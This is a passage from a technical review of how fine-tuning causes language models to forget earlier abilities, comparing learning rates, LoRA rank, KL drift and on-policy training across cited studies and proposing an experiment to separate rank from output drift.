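KL on the new task does not always determine how much a model forgets. In the small linear example from the section on safety training, the new task requires an input of typical size 10, while the old skill's input appears only as noise of size 1. If the outputs have random error with a variance of 1, KL is half the average squared change in the output. Learning the new skill alone gives a KL of 50, and completely erasing the old skill as well raises it only to 50.5.

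This example has an unusually weak link between the two tasks, and language models may behave more like the ParityMNIST network. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

Their study also doesn't test whether restricting fine-tuning helps. Every method they used produced full-rank updates, so they could not compare forgetting at different ranks. Sparsity could not explain RL's advantage either, since the updates were no longer sparse in 32-bit training.

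### Learning rate as a cause of forgetting

Some of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from high learning rates. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. (This is a different group from the one that measured the tax of RLHF.) They used two learning rates and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, an L2 penalty on weight changes, weight averaging and their own method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR).

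TALR gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Each token's weight is p^(1/τ), where p is the model's current probability for that token and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. At τ = 1, a token with probability 0.9 has 90 times the weight of one with probability 0.01, unless a minimum weight applies. A difficult token's weight increases as the model learns it.

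The table shows average scores in percent. General ability covers instruction following, mathematics and, for two of the models, programming.

| Method | Medical, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
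| Averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Full fine-tuning at the lower learning rate preserved about 31 points more general ability than at the higher rate, and scored only 2.4 points lower on the medical task. It also beat averaging at the higher rate on both measures. TALR helped most at the higher rate, where it preserved 12 points more general ability than full fine-tuning. It still lost far more general ability there than full fine-tuning did at the lower rate.

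LoRA did badly, but the test was unfair. It used the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, which are probably too low for LoRA, and it barely learned the medical task. Its average general score also includes 12.4% for one model, Gemma, at both learning rates, and identical scores from two different runs may indicate a technical fault.

Lin and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate with an upper bound on the loss of general ability:

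loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. For the same improvement, smaller steps reduce the bound, though never below k₁Δ. The bound describes an idealised update to the output probabilities. It also limits only the worst case, so a smaller bound does not prove that the actual loss is smaller. Learning rates can also be too low. When a programming model was trained on mathematics, a rate of 0.000005 worked best and 0.0000005 hindered learning.

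In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained six-million-parameter models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish, training every model to the same loss to control for how much it learned. Lower learning rates in fine-tuning caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low, halving it roughly doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

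Results at lower learning rates also weaken the claim that SFT forgets because its data come from outside the model. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) again trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting after SFT. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO on the new task, and the model kept essentially all of its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried no SFT learning rate below 0.00001 on their language tasks, and that is ten times the lower rate in the medical experiment. Lower rates might have narrowed the gap they found between SFT and RL.

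Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with an on-policy method, which trains on answers the model generates during training. They chose settings for Qwen2.5-7B based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while the on-policy method gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar exam questions, the on-policy method did better on both counts, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, compared with 23.3 and 9.9 for SFT. So on-policy data can still help after careful tuning, but the benefit depends on the task.

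Choosing the settings by chemistry performance alone would have added 2.2 points to SFT's gain and 7.1 to its loss. Joshi and colleagues also saw severe forgetting begin early in training, so stopping early would not have prevented it, although it would in the linear model of safety training. The size of the weight changes did not distinguish the runs that forgot from those that did not, which agrees with the ParityMNIST results. But Joshi and colleagues did not report KL, so we can't tell whether the lower rates worked by limiting drift.

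A lower learning rate does not always help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch of reasoning training at a rate of 0.00005 lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 0.00001, the score fell to 40.5%, and a second epoch raised it only to 41.6%. The model trained at the lower rate had also learned less of the new task. Both rates were higher than those in the medical experiment, so this result doesn't show what a much lower rate would do.

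### Low rank as one lever among several

The capacity and drift explanations are compatible. Limiting the rank may restrict how far the outputs can move, and smaller changes may preserve old abilities. Extra capacity would then do damage only when training uses it to change the outputs. A low learning rate, on-policy data or a KL penalty could prevent the same damage even with every weight trainable.

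Some earlier results fit this account. Das and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model rose with LoRA rank and was highest under full fine-tuning, although the models had not learned equally well. Coalson and Hong found almost no gap in capability between LoRA and full fine-tuning when they penalised KL, but they did not repeat the comparison without the penalty, so the gap may have been small even without it.

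Other results fit the drift explanation less well. In the PPO experiments at rank 8, removing the KL penalty let the outputs drift much further but lowered factual accuracy by only one more point. LoRA also forgot more than full fine-tuning, despite learning less, when Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. They used the same low learning rate for both methods, which may explain why LoRA learned so little, but not why it forgot more.

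Marek and colleagues find that forgetting can also occur because a model has little room left to store new information. They fine-tuned two models of the same size on Spanish while penalising KL on text that each model had generated itself. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was nearly full, so learning Spanish displaced some of its English. Restricting the number of values that fine-tuning may change would not create more room, because the limit is the capacity of the whole model.

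### An experiment to separate rank from drift

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying rank and KL independently, while comparing models at the same level of alignment.

| Comparison at equal alignment | Prediction if surplus freedom does the damage | Prediction if output drift does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the rank, keep KL the same | Capability falls | Capability stays the same |
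| Raise KL, keep the rank the same | Capability stays the same | Capability falls |

If capability fell in both comparisons, both explanations would be partly right. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Train copies of one model on the same alignment data, using LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning.
2. For each setup, try several learning rates and strengths of KL penalty, and save checkpoints throughout.
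3. Select checkpoints with the same alignment score and the same KL, then compare their capability across ranks.
4. Within each rank, select checkpoints with the same alignment score but different KL, and compare those.

Measuring KL on the alignment prompts gives a fairer test than measuring it on old-task prompts. KL on old-task prompts is very close to a measure of forgetting, because a model whose outputs there have not changed keeps its old scores. Some combinations of rank and KL may also be impossible, since a rank-1 model might not reach the required alignment without a large KL.

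Several studies have run parts of this experiment. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) varied the strength of a KL penalty within LoRA. Ordinary LoRA caused a lot of forgetting. A strong penalty nearly eliminated the forgetting but slightly reduced learning. Combining a weaker penalty with replay, which mixes in text resembling the model's earlier training data, cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average with no loss of learning. This supports the drift explanation's prediction in the second row, although replay may also have helped in other ways.

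Marek and colleagues varied the KL penalty under full fine-tuning and compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting but kept small or heavily pretrained models from reaching the target loss. Their penalty applied to text resembling the old training data, so this is the less informative version of the test.

Sliwa and colleagues varied LoRA's rank at several fixed penalty strengths, but their penalty applies to changes in the adapter's values, so KL could still differ between ranks. Joshi and colleagues list low-rank fine-tuning as an open question. None of these studies compared ranks at equal KL and equal alignment, so the prediction in the first row remains untested.
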